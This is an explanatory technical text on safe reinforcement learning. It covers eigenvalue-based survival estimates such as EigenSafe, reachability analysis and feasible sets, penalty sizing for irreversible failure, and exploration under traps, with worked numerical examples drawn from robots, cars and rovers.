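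The loss rate also distinguishes the two operators who had the same long-run occupancy. It is about 1,800 times as high for the one who never sheds load as for the one who occasionally forgets to.

Precursors are much easier to observe than failures. A machine that survives 10,000 steps spends about 470 of them strained, so its owner can estimate the strained share fairly well from one machine. The owner has to get the probability of 0.001 from other evidence, such as tests to destruction or other machines' failures, because a record without failures provides little information about it. Even without knowing this probability, the owner can use the strained share to tell whether a change has made the machine safer, as long as the change doesn't alter the danger of each strained step.

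This works only for failures that pass through the precursor. If the machine can also fail directly from the normal state with probability 0.00005, the loss rate doubles to 0.000095 while the strained share stays at 4.7%, so an owner who watched only for strain would miss half the risk.

There are also two ways to measure the strained share. One is to look at all machines working at a given moment, which gives α. The other is to follow machines that survive a long period and record how much of it they spent strained, which gives the quasi-ergodic measure. Colonius and Rasmussen's formula for this measure multiplies α(i) by vᵢ. In the example, the first share is 4.74% and the second is 4.72%. The second is lower because a machine that was strained in the middle of the period had to survive the strain to be counted.

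The gap grows as strain becomes more dangerous. If a strained machine fails with probability 0.2, recovers with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays strained, 2.5% of the machines working at a given moment are strained, but long-term survivors have spent only 1.3% of their time strained. Multiplying 1.3% by 0.2 gives about half the true loss rate.

### From walking robots to a learned eigenvalue

Robotics researchers have used this eigenvalue to study walking robots, which may take many steps before they fall. *First Passage Value* (2014) describes how to model the robot, its controller and the terrain as one Markov chain and predict the number of steps before a fall. If the fallen state stays in the matrix, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to that state, so λ is the second largest. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*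 (2019) applies the method to two-legged robots with learned policies and calls the quasi-stationary distribution "metastable".

Both need a table of transition probabilities between a finite number of states, which soon becomes impractical for a robot with many joints or a camera. *EigenSafe*, published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, learns λ and a safety score for each state from recorded experience.

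The method starts from a function that equals 1 in every safe state and 0 after failure. An operator replaces the function's value in each state with its expected value one step later, under the robot's current policy. Applying the operator once gives the probability of surviving one step, and applying it t times gives the probability of surviving t steps. With finitely many states, the operator is simply multiplication by Q. Its largest eigenvalue is again λ, and the corresponding eigenfunction φ plays the part of v. For large t,

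P(τ > t, starting from x) ≈ c φ(x) λᵗ,

where c is a constant. The policy as a whole thus gets one number, λ, and each state gets a score, φ(x), relative to the others. The paper points out that reachability methods based on the probability of staying safe for ever give zero everywhere unless the robot can make failure impossible, so they cannot rank states. The eigenfunction can still rank them.

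A small grid illustrates the two measures. Each cell has an arrow, and the robot moves in that direction with probability 0.6. It moves to each of the other three neighbouring cells, or stays where it is, with probability 0.1 each. Leaving the map or entering a grey cell is a permanent failure. *EigenSafe* plots survival from three different cells on a logarithmic scale, and the curves end up with the same slope, which corresponds to λ. The cells' scores range from 0.286 to 1.000. After many steps, a robot that started in the lowest-scoring cell is only 28.6% as likely to have survived as one that started in the highest. The best cell is always set to 1, whatever its actual risk, so a score of 1.000 does not mean that the cell is safe.

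### The learning rule

To choose between actions, the robot needs a score ψ(x, u) for taking action u in state x. Suppose the data contain a step from x to x′, where the next action is u′. The learning rule adjusts λ and ψ to reduce the average of

[ψ(x′, u′) − λψ(x, u)]²,

counting ψ(x′, u′) as zero if x′ is a failure. A second penalty keeps the highest score at 1, since otherwise a score of zero everywhere would fit perfectly.

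The rule works like power iteration, which finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling the result. For the example machine, both working states can start with a score of 1. After one multiplication by Q, the strained state's score is 0.9990 times the normal state's. The next two rounds give ratios of 0.9982 and 0.9976, and the ratio approaches 0.9953. Each round removes about a fifth of the remaining error because the second eigenvalue is 0.789 times the first.

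Other eigenvalues also satisfy the equation behind the learning rule. The appendix to *EigenSafe* proves that every real eigenfunction except the intended one is negative somewhere, so an optional penalty on negative scores steers the learner away from the others. The rule needs no discount factor, so it avoids the short effective time horizon that discounting imposes.

The policy must then keep λ above a target λ₀. Because λ is a property of the whole system, adjusting a policy to it is hard, so the method instead requires the expected next score to be at least λ₀ψ(x, u) for every state and action. The appendix proves that a condition of this form is equivalent to the limit on λ.

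### Simulated robots

*EigenSafe* tests the method on four simulated tasks, in which reward depends on speed or progress and safety is a separate requirement:

| Task | Safety requirement | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|
| running robot | keep the torso below a set height | 200 steps |
| hopping robot | keep the torso above a set height | 400 steps |
| lunar lander | limits on speed, tilt and sideways position | 400 steps |
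| four-legged robot | keep a ball on a plate on its back | 400 steps |

The three baselines were soft actor-critic (SAC), which pursued reward without a safety constraint; RESPO, which used a learned prediction of future violations; and EFPPO, which searched over a cost budget. For each method and task, the researchers trained four policies and ran five test episodes in each of the last three evaluations. They plotted total reward against the number of steps before the first failure. According to the paper, EigenSafe had the best balance of the two in all four tasks, although the introduction more cautiously describes the results as comparable to modern baselines.

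The estimates of λ rose towards 1 in every task, which is encouraging, but small differences between values near 1 can produce large differences in survival. Ignoring the effect of the start, a policy with λ = 0.999 survives 400 steps 67% of the time, and one with λ = 0.9999 survives 96% of the time. An error in the fourth decimal place can therefore matter more than the choice of method. The experiments also set the target λ₀ to exactly 1, which pushes a policy towards safety but does not specify how much risk its owner would accept.

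### A bowl of almonds

The hardware test used a UR3 robot arm, which had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour the almonds into a pan. Spilling almonds outside the pan or hitting something counted as a failure. People operated the arm by remote control to record 150 successful attempts and 203 failures, deliberately including at least 50 of each of four kinds of failure.

A policy trained to imitate these recordings proposed 50 actions at each step. EigenSafe scored them, and the arm carried out the one ranked tenth. Choosing the top-ranked action worked less well, which the paper attributes to unreliable scores for actions unlike any in the recordings. From the tenth rank down, better-ranked actions led to more successes and fewer failures. The arm did better with the tenth-ranked action than with the unfiltered policy or a policy trained only on the successful attempts. In one unfiltered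 run, the score dropped when the arm gripped the bowl badly, before any almonds fell.

Each version had 20 trials. Even if all 20 were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The trials are better evidence that the scores rank actions usefully than that the arm is safe.

The learned λ would not settle the second question either. It describes the people who made the recordings, and 58% of those recordings end in failure, partly because the researchers wanted many examples of failure. The filtered arm follows a different policy, with a different λ that nobody estimated.

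### When the working states are not connected

According to the appendix, the theory's assumptions are mild for physical robots because random noise eventually carries a robot to every part of a connected safe region. This is plausible for a robot that walks around a room, but less so for the almond task, in which the arm grasps, lifts, carries and pours in that order and does not go back. The scores may still be useful for that task, but the theorem does not explain why.

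In *SafetyDrift*, an agent's risk level never falls, so the eigenvalues of the transition matrix for the working states are the probabilities of staying at each level, which are 0.54, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.93. The largest, λ, belongs to the "critical" level. In the long run all surviving agents are at that level, and 7% of them commit a violation at each step. If a developer replaced the 13% chance of jumping from "mild" straight to a violation with an extra 13% chance of staying at "mild", this would prevent many early violations, but λ would remain 0.93.

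λ can be even less informative when the working states are not connected at all. In the earlier fleet where only half of the units could fail, λ is 1 because the other half never fails. There may also be more than one quasi-stationary distribution.

λ also leaves out a one-time risk at the start. Suppose a spacecraft has a 5% chance of exploding at launch and a 0.1% hazard in each year after that. It cannot return to the launch pad, so λ is 0.999 a year. Calculated from λ alone, the chance of loss over ten years is about 1%, but the actual chance is about 6%. If a catastrophe can happen only during one dangerous transition, nearly all of the risk is in the starting factor v rather than in λ.

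### When failure comes too early

Populations may die out before the survivors settle into the quasi-stationary distribution. How fast they settle depends on the spectral gap, the distance between the largest eigenvalue and the rest. Méléard and Villemonais simulate a population whose size changes at random and whose extinction rate is the same at every size. The distribution of sizes settles at a rate of 0.098. At an extinction rate of 0.001, almost every population is still alive when the distribution is close to its limit. At a rate of 0.5, only about three populations in ten million survive to that point.

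The loss rate in this simulation is constant from the start because extinction is equally likely at every size. When some states are more dangerous than others, the loss rate changes until the distribution settles, and if the extinction rate is high, nearly all losses occur before then.

Without a gap in magnitude between the largest eigenvalue and the rest, the rate may never settle. Suppose a machine alternates between two modes and fails with probability 0.2 on leaving the first and 0.8 on leaving the second. The eigenvalues are 0.4 and −0.4, which are equal in magnitude. An eigenvalue of 0.4 would normally imply a steady loss of 60% a step, but the hazard alternates between 20% and 80% for as long as the machine survives. *EigenSafe* excludes such cycles by assumption and acknowledges that a robot with little noise may take a long time to mix.

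### When conditions change

The calculation also assumes that Q stays the same. If Q changes, the probability of survival depends on a product of different matrices, and no single λ describes it. When changes are slow, a separate λ for each period may be good enough. If cold weather doubles the example machine's chance of becoming strained to 0.02, survivors are strained 9.1% of the time in winter and the loss rate is 0.0000905. Using the summer rate would underestimate the winter risk by almost half. The machine adjusts in only about 20 steps, so a separate rate for each season works well.

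An agent that is still learning is a harder case because each update to its policy changes Q. The score then describes a policy that the agent has already begun to change. *EigenSafe* acknowledges that its method may overestimate safety in some regions until the policy stabilises. An inexperienced robot is most likely to need a warning during this period.

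## Reachability: from which states failure can still be avoided

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. With full braking, it hits the wall after two seconds, at 10 m/s. If the unsafe set U contains only collisions, the car's unsafe occupancy is zero until it hits the wall.

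A second earlier the car was 50 m from the wall, and the driver could still have stopped. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds the boundary between states where a crash can still be avoided and states where it can't. A first-passage probability is calculated for one policy, so for a driver who never brakes it is 100% over a long enough horizon, however far away the wall is. Reachability analysis uses the best policy from each state, so it can show whether a crash was unavoidable or resulted from bad driving.

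### Feasible and irrecoverable states

The feasible set, which control engineers also call the viability kernel, contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A state is irrecoverable if it lies outside both U and the feasible set. At speed v and distance d, the car's state is feasible if d ≥ v²/10, so the car needs 10 m at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. *CrossSafe* (2026), which develops safety filters for different robot bodies, uses "backward reachable set" for the states from which every policy eventually fails.

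Each policy also has its own feasible set, which may be smaller. At 20 m/s, a driver who takes a second to react needs 60 m to stop, while one who reacts faster needs only 40 m. A record of the states from which one controller crashed therefore does not show that the crashes were unavoidable.

Irrecoverable states can outnumber feasible ones. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a test system that works much like the car. A point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and both its position and its speed must stay within 5 units of zero. Every state inside these limits is labelled safe, but by the braking formula only about 42% of them are feasible. If an experimenter drew starting states uniformly from inside the limits, about 58% of the runs would end in a violation even under the best controller.

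From every feasible state, at least one action leads to a feasible state, since otherwise failure would be unavoidable. An agent in a feasible state that knows which states are feasible can therefore stay safe forever by checking only that each next step leads to one of them.

### The worst margin along the best trajectory

Let g(s) be a safety margin that is negative in U and zero or positive elsewhere. If the outcome of each action is certain, the reachability value of a state is the worst margin along the best trajectory from it:

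V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over time of g(sₜ).

The feasible set contains the states with V(s) ≥ 0. For the car, let g be the distance to the wall, with any distance the car would travel beyond the wall counted as negative. Full braking is the best policy, so V = d − v²/10. In the opening example, V is −10 m, although the car is still 30 m from the wall.

A recursion gives the same value. If s′ is the state that follows s when the agent takes action a, then

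V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation of Hamilton–Jacobi type, and the method is usually called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert, describes a standard version that also includes an adversary, which chooses disturbances such as wind to make the outcome as bad as possible. A state is then feasible only if the controller can avoid failure under every disturbance the model allows.

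Some applications use a finite horizon, and their safe set shrinks as the horizon grows. With a one-second horizon, the car in the example would count as safe because it would still be 12.5 m from the wall at the end. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a horizon long enough to approximate the permanent set for road vehicles.

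The recursion is awkward for a learning algorithm because it can have many solutions. If every state has a margin of at least 1, V = −5 everywhere satisfies it, and a learner that started with this guess would never correct it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, credit Jaime Fisac and colleagues with the usual remedy, a discounted version from 2019:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

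For γ below 1 this equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. But the solution mixes the present margin with the worst future one, and this can move the boundary. The table shows the car under full braking at one-second intervals, as if the wall were a line on the road that the car could cross.

| Seconds from now | Margin (m) | V, no discounting | V, γ = 0.9 | V, γ = 0.8 |
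|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −10 | −3.0 | +3.1 |
| 1 | 12.5 | −10 | −6.6 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −8.8 | −7.6 |
| 3 | −7.5 | −10 | −9.8 | −9.5 |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With γ = 0.8, the car that can no longer stop in time has a positive value, so a monitor would wrongly report that the car can still stop. Researchers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, which makes learning slower and less stable.

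### The probability of staying safe

When outcomes are random, we can ask for the highest probability of staying out of U. Let pₙ(s) be that probability over the next n steps. It is 0 for every state in U. For all other states p₀(s) = 1, and

pₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) pₙ(s′), summed over the next states s′.

*Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) credits Abate and colleagues with solving this kind of problem by dynamic programming in 2008. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) treats the finite-horizon case with both dynamic and linear programming.

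Suppose that a normal machine becomes strained with probability 0.05 at each step and otherwise stays normal. A strained machine fails permanently with probability 0.10 and otherwise stays strained. In either state the operator can switch to a backup that never fails, but the switch itself has a 15% chance of causing a permanent failure. Three rounds of the recursion give:

| Steps ahead | Normal | Strained, carry on | Strained, switch | Strained, best choice |
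|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.765 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the third row, carrying on gives 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, and the normal machine's figure is 0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.988. The operator of a strained machine should carry on if one step remains and switch if two or more remain. A limit on the risk of the next step alone would favour the wrong action whenever two or more steps remain.

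The best probability of staying safe for ever is 0.85 from both working states, since a machine that keeps running will eventually become strained. Only the backup is feasible in the strict sense. Without the backup, the probability would be zero from both working states, and ranking them would require a finite horizon or a relative score such as *EigenSafe*'s.

Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) use a long-run average to calculate the unlimited version in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*. They make every unsafe state absorbing in the model, even if the real system could leave it, and give a reward of 1 for each step outside U. The long-run average is then 1 for a run that never fails and 0 for a run that does, so the best expected average is the highest probability of never failing, which is 0.85 for the machine. Long-run occupancy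 can therefore be used to calculate reachability if the modeller makes failure permanent.

The method needs no discount factor and gives a safe set for each level of confidence. Omidi and colleagues tested it on a point moving along a line and on an inverted pendulum. Its boundaries agreed with those of an undiscounted method, while the boundaries of discounted versions moved with the discount factor. Lowering the required confidence from 100% towards 40% almost doubled the pendulum's safe set but made little difference for the moving point.

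A state can be rated 100% safe simply because the simulations missed a rare way to fail. Omidi and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 100 simulations of each state and action, and a transition with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in them.

### Constraining a learner to the feasible set

In 2022, Yu and colleagues brought these ideas into constrained reinforcement learning. They objected that a limit on expected cumulative cost spreads the danger at one moment over the whole trajectory, and so gives no rigorous definition or guarantee of safety. A car has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment, because a safe average distance can still include a collision.

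The objection holds for limits above zero. If costs are never negative and their expected total is zero, the probability of a violation is zero. But no policy can meet a limit of zero from a state where failure is already unavoidable, and in practice agents trained under such a limit often do almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues give the agent different objectives for feasible and infeasible starting states. From feasible states, it maximises reward while keeping the worst future violation at zero or below. From infeasible states, it ignores reward and minimises the worst violation. Because the algorithm does not know the boundary between the two sets in advance, it learns a separate penalty weight for each state. In infeasible states the constraint can never hold, so the weight rises to a preset maximum, where it outweighs the reward. Within the feasible set, safety restricts the agent's choice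 of action only near the boundary, and the agent can pursue reward freely further inside.

For the point on a line, the learned feasible set closely matched the one from a numerical solver. A controller based on a barrier function, a hand-designed measure of danger, found a smaller set. In a second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside that band. The new method ended with no violations and tracked the circle accurately inside the band. The barrier method also had no violations, but its quadrotor only moved horizontally. Two methods based on cumulative costs or penalties got more reward by leaving the band.

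After training, the method also had the best constraint satisfaction on three Safety Gym tasks, with returns similar to or higher than those of the other constrained methods. Early in training, however, it had more violations because it explores the edge of the feasible set. This is a serious drawback if the first violation destroys the robot.

### After the point of no return

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) raises two objections to this design. The first is that the design assumes actions have deterministic outcomes. The second is that minimising the worst violation does not make an agent return to safety when it can. For example, if a violation of size 10 is unavoidable, an agent that then returns to safety has the same worst violation as one that goes on to have a thousand violations of size 9.

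RESPO uses the discounted sum of violations in irrecoverable states. In a deterministic system with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy provably returns to the feasible set whenever a return is possible. In random systems, RESPO estimates the probability φ of a future violation under the safest policy, then weights reward by 1 − φ and cost by φ.

A cumulative cost helps less when failure is permanent, because the agent cannot return to safety. The driver in the opening example should still brake, because braking halves the impact speed and removes three quarters of the energy. A cost of 1 for every step after the collision rewards braking only for delaying the collision by half a second, not for making it less severe. A designer who wants the agent to reduce unavoidable harm has to include the severity of the impact in the cost.

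Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safety methods and an unconstrained learner in six simulated environments. According to the paper, RESPO had the best balance of reward and violations in all six. In one task, where an agent had to reach buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. The comparison with this older method is somewhat unequal, because the environments or policies were random and its theory covers only deterministic ones.

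Tests on variants of RESPO suggest that both its main parts matter. When the researchers replaced cumulative cost with worst violation, violations rose sharply. A standard constrained learner with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. RESPO kept both off the walls throughout and usually kept them the required distance apart, while the baselines hit the wall. Ganai and colleagues leave open how to limit violations during training and how to guarantee safety for an agent with a single lifetime.

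*Safe Score Matching* (2026) still uses the split between the two sides of the boundary. It applies the 2022 formulation to policies built on diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values.

### How large a penalty must be

A simpler approach is to penalise failure heavily enough that no reward can make up for it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate how large the penalty must be. They treat unsafe states as absorbing and apply a penalty of C at every step after failure. Their key assumption is that failure follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state, whatever the agent does. For a car, H is the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

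Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C for ever. A safe action leaves the agent able to earn at least r_min for ever. With discounting, the safe action is certain to be better if

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min,

which gives C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the minimum penalties are:

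| Steps to failure, H | Minimum C per step | Equivalent single penalty at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 0.495 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 23,163 | 2.3 million |

A car at 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop, or 40 steps at ten decisions a second. The single penalty for a crash must therefore be about 50, which is less than the discounted reward of 100 that a perfect agent could earn. But if a failure takes 1,000 steps to happen, the penalty must be over two million, and rewards of 1 may have little influence on what the agent learns. Discounting causes most of this increase. With γ = 0.9999, a penalty of 0.105 per step is enough for the same delay. If the delay has no upper limit, as with slow wear in a bearing, no finite penalty is enough for every case.

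Choosing a penalty is harder when outcomes are random, because a larger penalty also lowers the value of acceptable actions that carry a small risk. An appendix to the paper sketches a formula for this case, which a penalty can satisfy only if there is a clear gap in risk between acceptable and unsafe actions. For example, if every action has either less than a 1% chance of eventual failure or at least a 50% chance of failure within ten steps, a penalty of 1.24 per step is enough. In practice, risks often vary continuously, and it's then unclear whether any single penalty would correctly separate acceptable actions from unsafe ones.

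Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that learns a model of the robot, predicts ten steps ahead and adjusts C to the rewards it has seen. On four simulated robots, it matched or exceeded the rewards of several methods without such a model, with a fraction of the safety violations. The proof requires a model whose range of predictions always contains the true next state, and assumes the worst prediction in that range. The researchers found the worst case too conservative, so the practical version averages over predictions and the proof does not cover it. This version still had some violations during training.

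### Records without accidents

A data set with no unsafe states can still contain irrecoverable ones. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of robot recordings in which somebody stops the robot just before it hits an obstacle. Every recorded state satisfies the constraint, but the last few would have led to a collision without the intervention. A learner that treats all the data as safe may copy the robot's path towards the obstacle and collide.

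Whether those last states are irrecoverable depends on who can intervene. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assume an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere, which makes the moment before a collision recoverable. This assumption is natural for a supervised robot in a laboratory, but the car 30 m from the wall has no such action.

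The method of Xue and colleagues, PROCO, assumes nobody will intervene. A large language model turns a written description of the constraint into a cost function that also labels states close to danger as unsafe. The researchers check this function against the safe data and up to 100 unsafe examples. A learned model of the system then simulates what could have happened after each recorded state. Like Thomas and colleagues, they assume that failure follows within a bounded number of steps. They added PROCO to three existing methods and tested each on 17 tasks, using training data without violations:

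| Existing method | Tasks safe without PROCO | Tasks safe with PROCO | Mean reward without | Mean reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The agents are much safer but earn much less reward. The safety test is also looser than the theory. An agent passed if its mean cost, scaled by ten, was at most 1, which appears to allow up to ten unsafe steps per episode. The paper uses reachability to train the agents, but its main score still measures time spent unsafe.

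### Two approaches from 2026

Many robots use a safety filter, which lets an ordinary policy act until it reaches the edge of the feasible set and then overrides it. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy which ignores safety may keep pushing against the edge, and the overrides then make the robot jerk back and forth. Their method learns one policy for both reward and safety. Roughly, an action's value is the smaller of the reward it can lead to and the policy's reachability value. Reward above the reachability value doesn't raise the action's value, so the agent has to improve its safety before it can benefit from more reward.

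For finite systems, they prove that learning converges and that the resulting policy never leaves its safe set. They report near-zero violations in experiments with neural networks on continuous tasks, which the proof does not cover. Because the method compares metres of margin with units of reward, the designer also has to choose a scale that makes the two comparable.

Chen and colleagues focus on estimating the reachability value accurately. The usual learning rule passes information about a fall back only one step per update, along with any errors in the estimate. Their rule looks ahead a random number of steps, averaging 100 in the main version, and takes the worst margin over those steps. It sometimes includes the current estimate at the end, but less often as the look-ahead grows.

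They tested the rule on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to keep its balance and avoid obstacles. The rule placed the boundary of the safe set and estimated the margin more accurately than one-step learning did, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The values apply to the robot's existing policy, so a warning means that this policy is about to fail, though another policy might still recover.

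### Conservatism, dimension and model error

Planning for the worst disturbance can make the feasible set very small. If the model includes wet roads, on which the car can slow by only 4 m/s each second, the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it includes ice that allows only 1 m/s each second, the car needs 200 m, and few drivers in a city could keep that much road clear ahead. With noise that has no upper limit, such as a normally distributed push, the set is often empty. Omidi and colleagues avoid this by cutting off their noise at fixed bounds. Without the cut-off, the pendulum would have some chance of leaving its limits at every step and would certainly leave them eventually.

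Lowering the required confidence doesn't help in that case, but a finite horizon does. Worst-case analysis remains useful when the bounds are physical, such as a motor's maximum torque, or when an opponent really is choosing the disturbance.

The computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the car's position and speed, but a trillion for a system with six variables. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, grid methods have been practical only up to about six dimensions. The humanoid has 37 degrees of freedom, each with a position and a speed. Learned values can handle inputs of this size, and Yu and colleagues' largest task had 112 dimensions, but they lack the exact method's guarantee.

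The answer also depends on the model. If the model assumes that the car can slow by 5 m/s each second, a car travelling at 20 m/s and 45 m from the wall stops with 5 m to spare. If the real car can slow by only 4 m/s each second, it hits the wall at about 6 m/s. An engineer can allow for such errors by adding a margin, which shrinks the feasible set. A margin does not help with a hazard that is missing from U, because the calculation treats states that lead to it as safe, however accurate the dynamics are.

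Learned values also need to be checked for discounting before anyone reads them as probabilities. RESPO's estimate of φ multiplies the next state's value by γ at each step outside U, so under a fixed policy it converges to the expected value of γ^τ, the discounted occupancy of a permanent failure. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps scores 0.37. The score can still rank states by danger, but an operator who read it as a 37% chance of failure would badly underestimate the risk.

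Test labels can be wrong as well. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording will stay safe, and acknowledge that this can bias the labels. Xue and colleagues check their feasible set against another learned model that had seen many more violations, so they would miss any error common to both. A better test is to start many runs from states with similar scores and count how many fail, which is practical in a simulator but rarely possible with a machine that can fail only once.

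## Learning when mistakes cannot be undone

A planner with an accurate model can work out which states are feasible before it acts, but a learner has to find this out by acting, and one of its first experiments may be irreversible. Learning theorists judge a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. If average regret per step tends to zero as the number of steps grows, the learner ends up doing about as well as if it had known its environment from the start.

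Most guarantees of this kind assume that the learner can recover from any error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. Some authors reset the agent to its starting state after each episode, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious form compares the agent with the best policy from the states it has reached. Suppose a robot could earn one unit at each of 1,000 steps but falls into a pit at the first step. Its ordinary regret is about 1,000, but its regret measured from the states it reached is about 1, because no policy can earn anything in the pit.

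### Two doors

Suppose an agent is in a hall with two doors, and each door locks behind anyone who goes through it. One leads to a room that gives one unit of reward per step forever, and the other leads to a room that gives none. The agent cannot tell from the hall which door is which. The room without reward is a trap, a region that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve once it enters.

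Let p be the probability that a learner opens the left door. The learner has no information yet, so p is the same wherever the trap is. Over T steps, its expected regret is pT if the trap is on the left and (1 − p)T if it is on the right. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. In that case, average regret per step is at least one half, however large T is. Waiting in the hall does not help, since it gives no reward or information. The bound holds for any algorithm, because the proof makes no assumption about how the learner chooses.

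If the doors did not lock, the learner could try one and switch if the room was empty. It would lose a step or two, and its average regret would tend to zero.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that traps prevent average regret from vanishing even when the learner has only a finite list of possible environments. Giving the learner a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment on the list, does not solve the problem. A learner that gives the left door a 10% chance of hiding the trap should open that door, but its expected average regret is then 10%, and later experience cannot reduce that regret. Such a prior is unlearnable, meaning that no algorithm brings expected average regret to zero as the horizon grows.

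Some priors with traps are learnable because the learner can gather evidence about the danger without being exposed to it. Suppose that listening at the doors takes one step and indicates the right door 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. A learner that listens eleven times and follows the majority chooses the trap about 0.03% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, it loses eleven steps to listening and an average of 0.3 steps to the trap.

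### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, and they turn this property into a safety requirement. Their agent has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible environments. Its exploration policy is safe at level 0.98 if, when somebody recalls the agent at a random time, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least 0.98 under its belief. A robot helicopter that explores this way can very probably land whenever the experiment ends. In an ergodic environment, every policy is safe at level 1.

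Three simpler definitions of safety fail. Labelling individual states or actions as safe ignores how often the agent uses them. An action with a 10% chance of leading into a trap may be acceptable once, but an agent that keeps repeating it will eventually be trapped. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough either. If the upper and lower paths are equally likely to be the way back, and the wrong one is fatal, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting home. Planning with the average of the possible environments also fails. Suppose a gate is equally likely to be permanently jammed or to work normally. In the average model, each push has a 50% chance of opening it, so ten pushes succeed 99.9% of the time. In reality, ten pushes have the same 50% chance of success as one, because a jammed gate never opens.

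Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain. Planning has two steps. The first finds the best way home from each state and a lower bound on its chance of success. The second uses a constrained MDP to find the exploration policy that is expected to yield the most new information while keeping the overall bound above the safety level. After every move, the agent updates its belief and plans again.

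The second step is a linear programme over discounted occupancy. Discounting is equivalent to a random deadline, which here is the recall, so the programme can weight each state's occupancy by the chance of getting home from that state.

In the first experiment, an agent explored a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, so it could strand itself. On one map, a move east was safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. The penalty for uncertainty was twice as large as necessary, so the method treated the 20% risk as 40%. The agent made the move with a safety level of 0.6 but not with a level of 1. On randomly generated maps, the safe explorers uncovered more of the terrain than ordinary ones, which tended to get stuck early.

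The second experiment simulated a rover on a real piece of Martian terrain, two kilometres by one, for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its map.

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no constraint | 3,214 |

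The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, and a rover that applied the 0.98 level to the average model did no better. Safe planning took about 6 seconds per step at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 seconds without a constraint.

The safety level applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. In the published algorithm, the agent takes its current position as the new home whenever it plans. If 50 successive plans each used up the 2% risk that a level of 0.98 allows, the agent would have only about a 36% chance of still being able to retrace its route. An agent can also cause harm and still be able to return home. For example, the constraint would prevent a rover from crushing an instrument and driving back only if the model's states included the instrument's condition.

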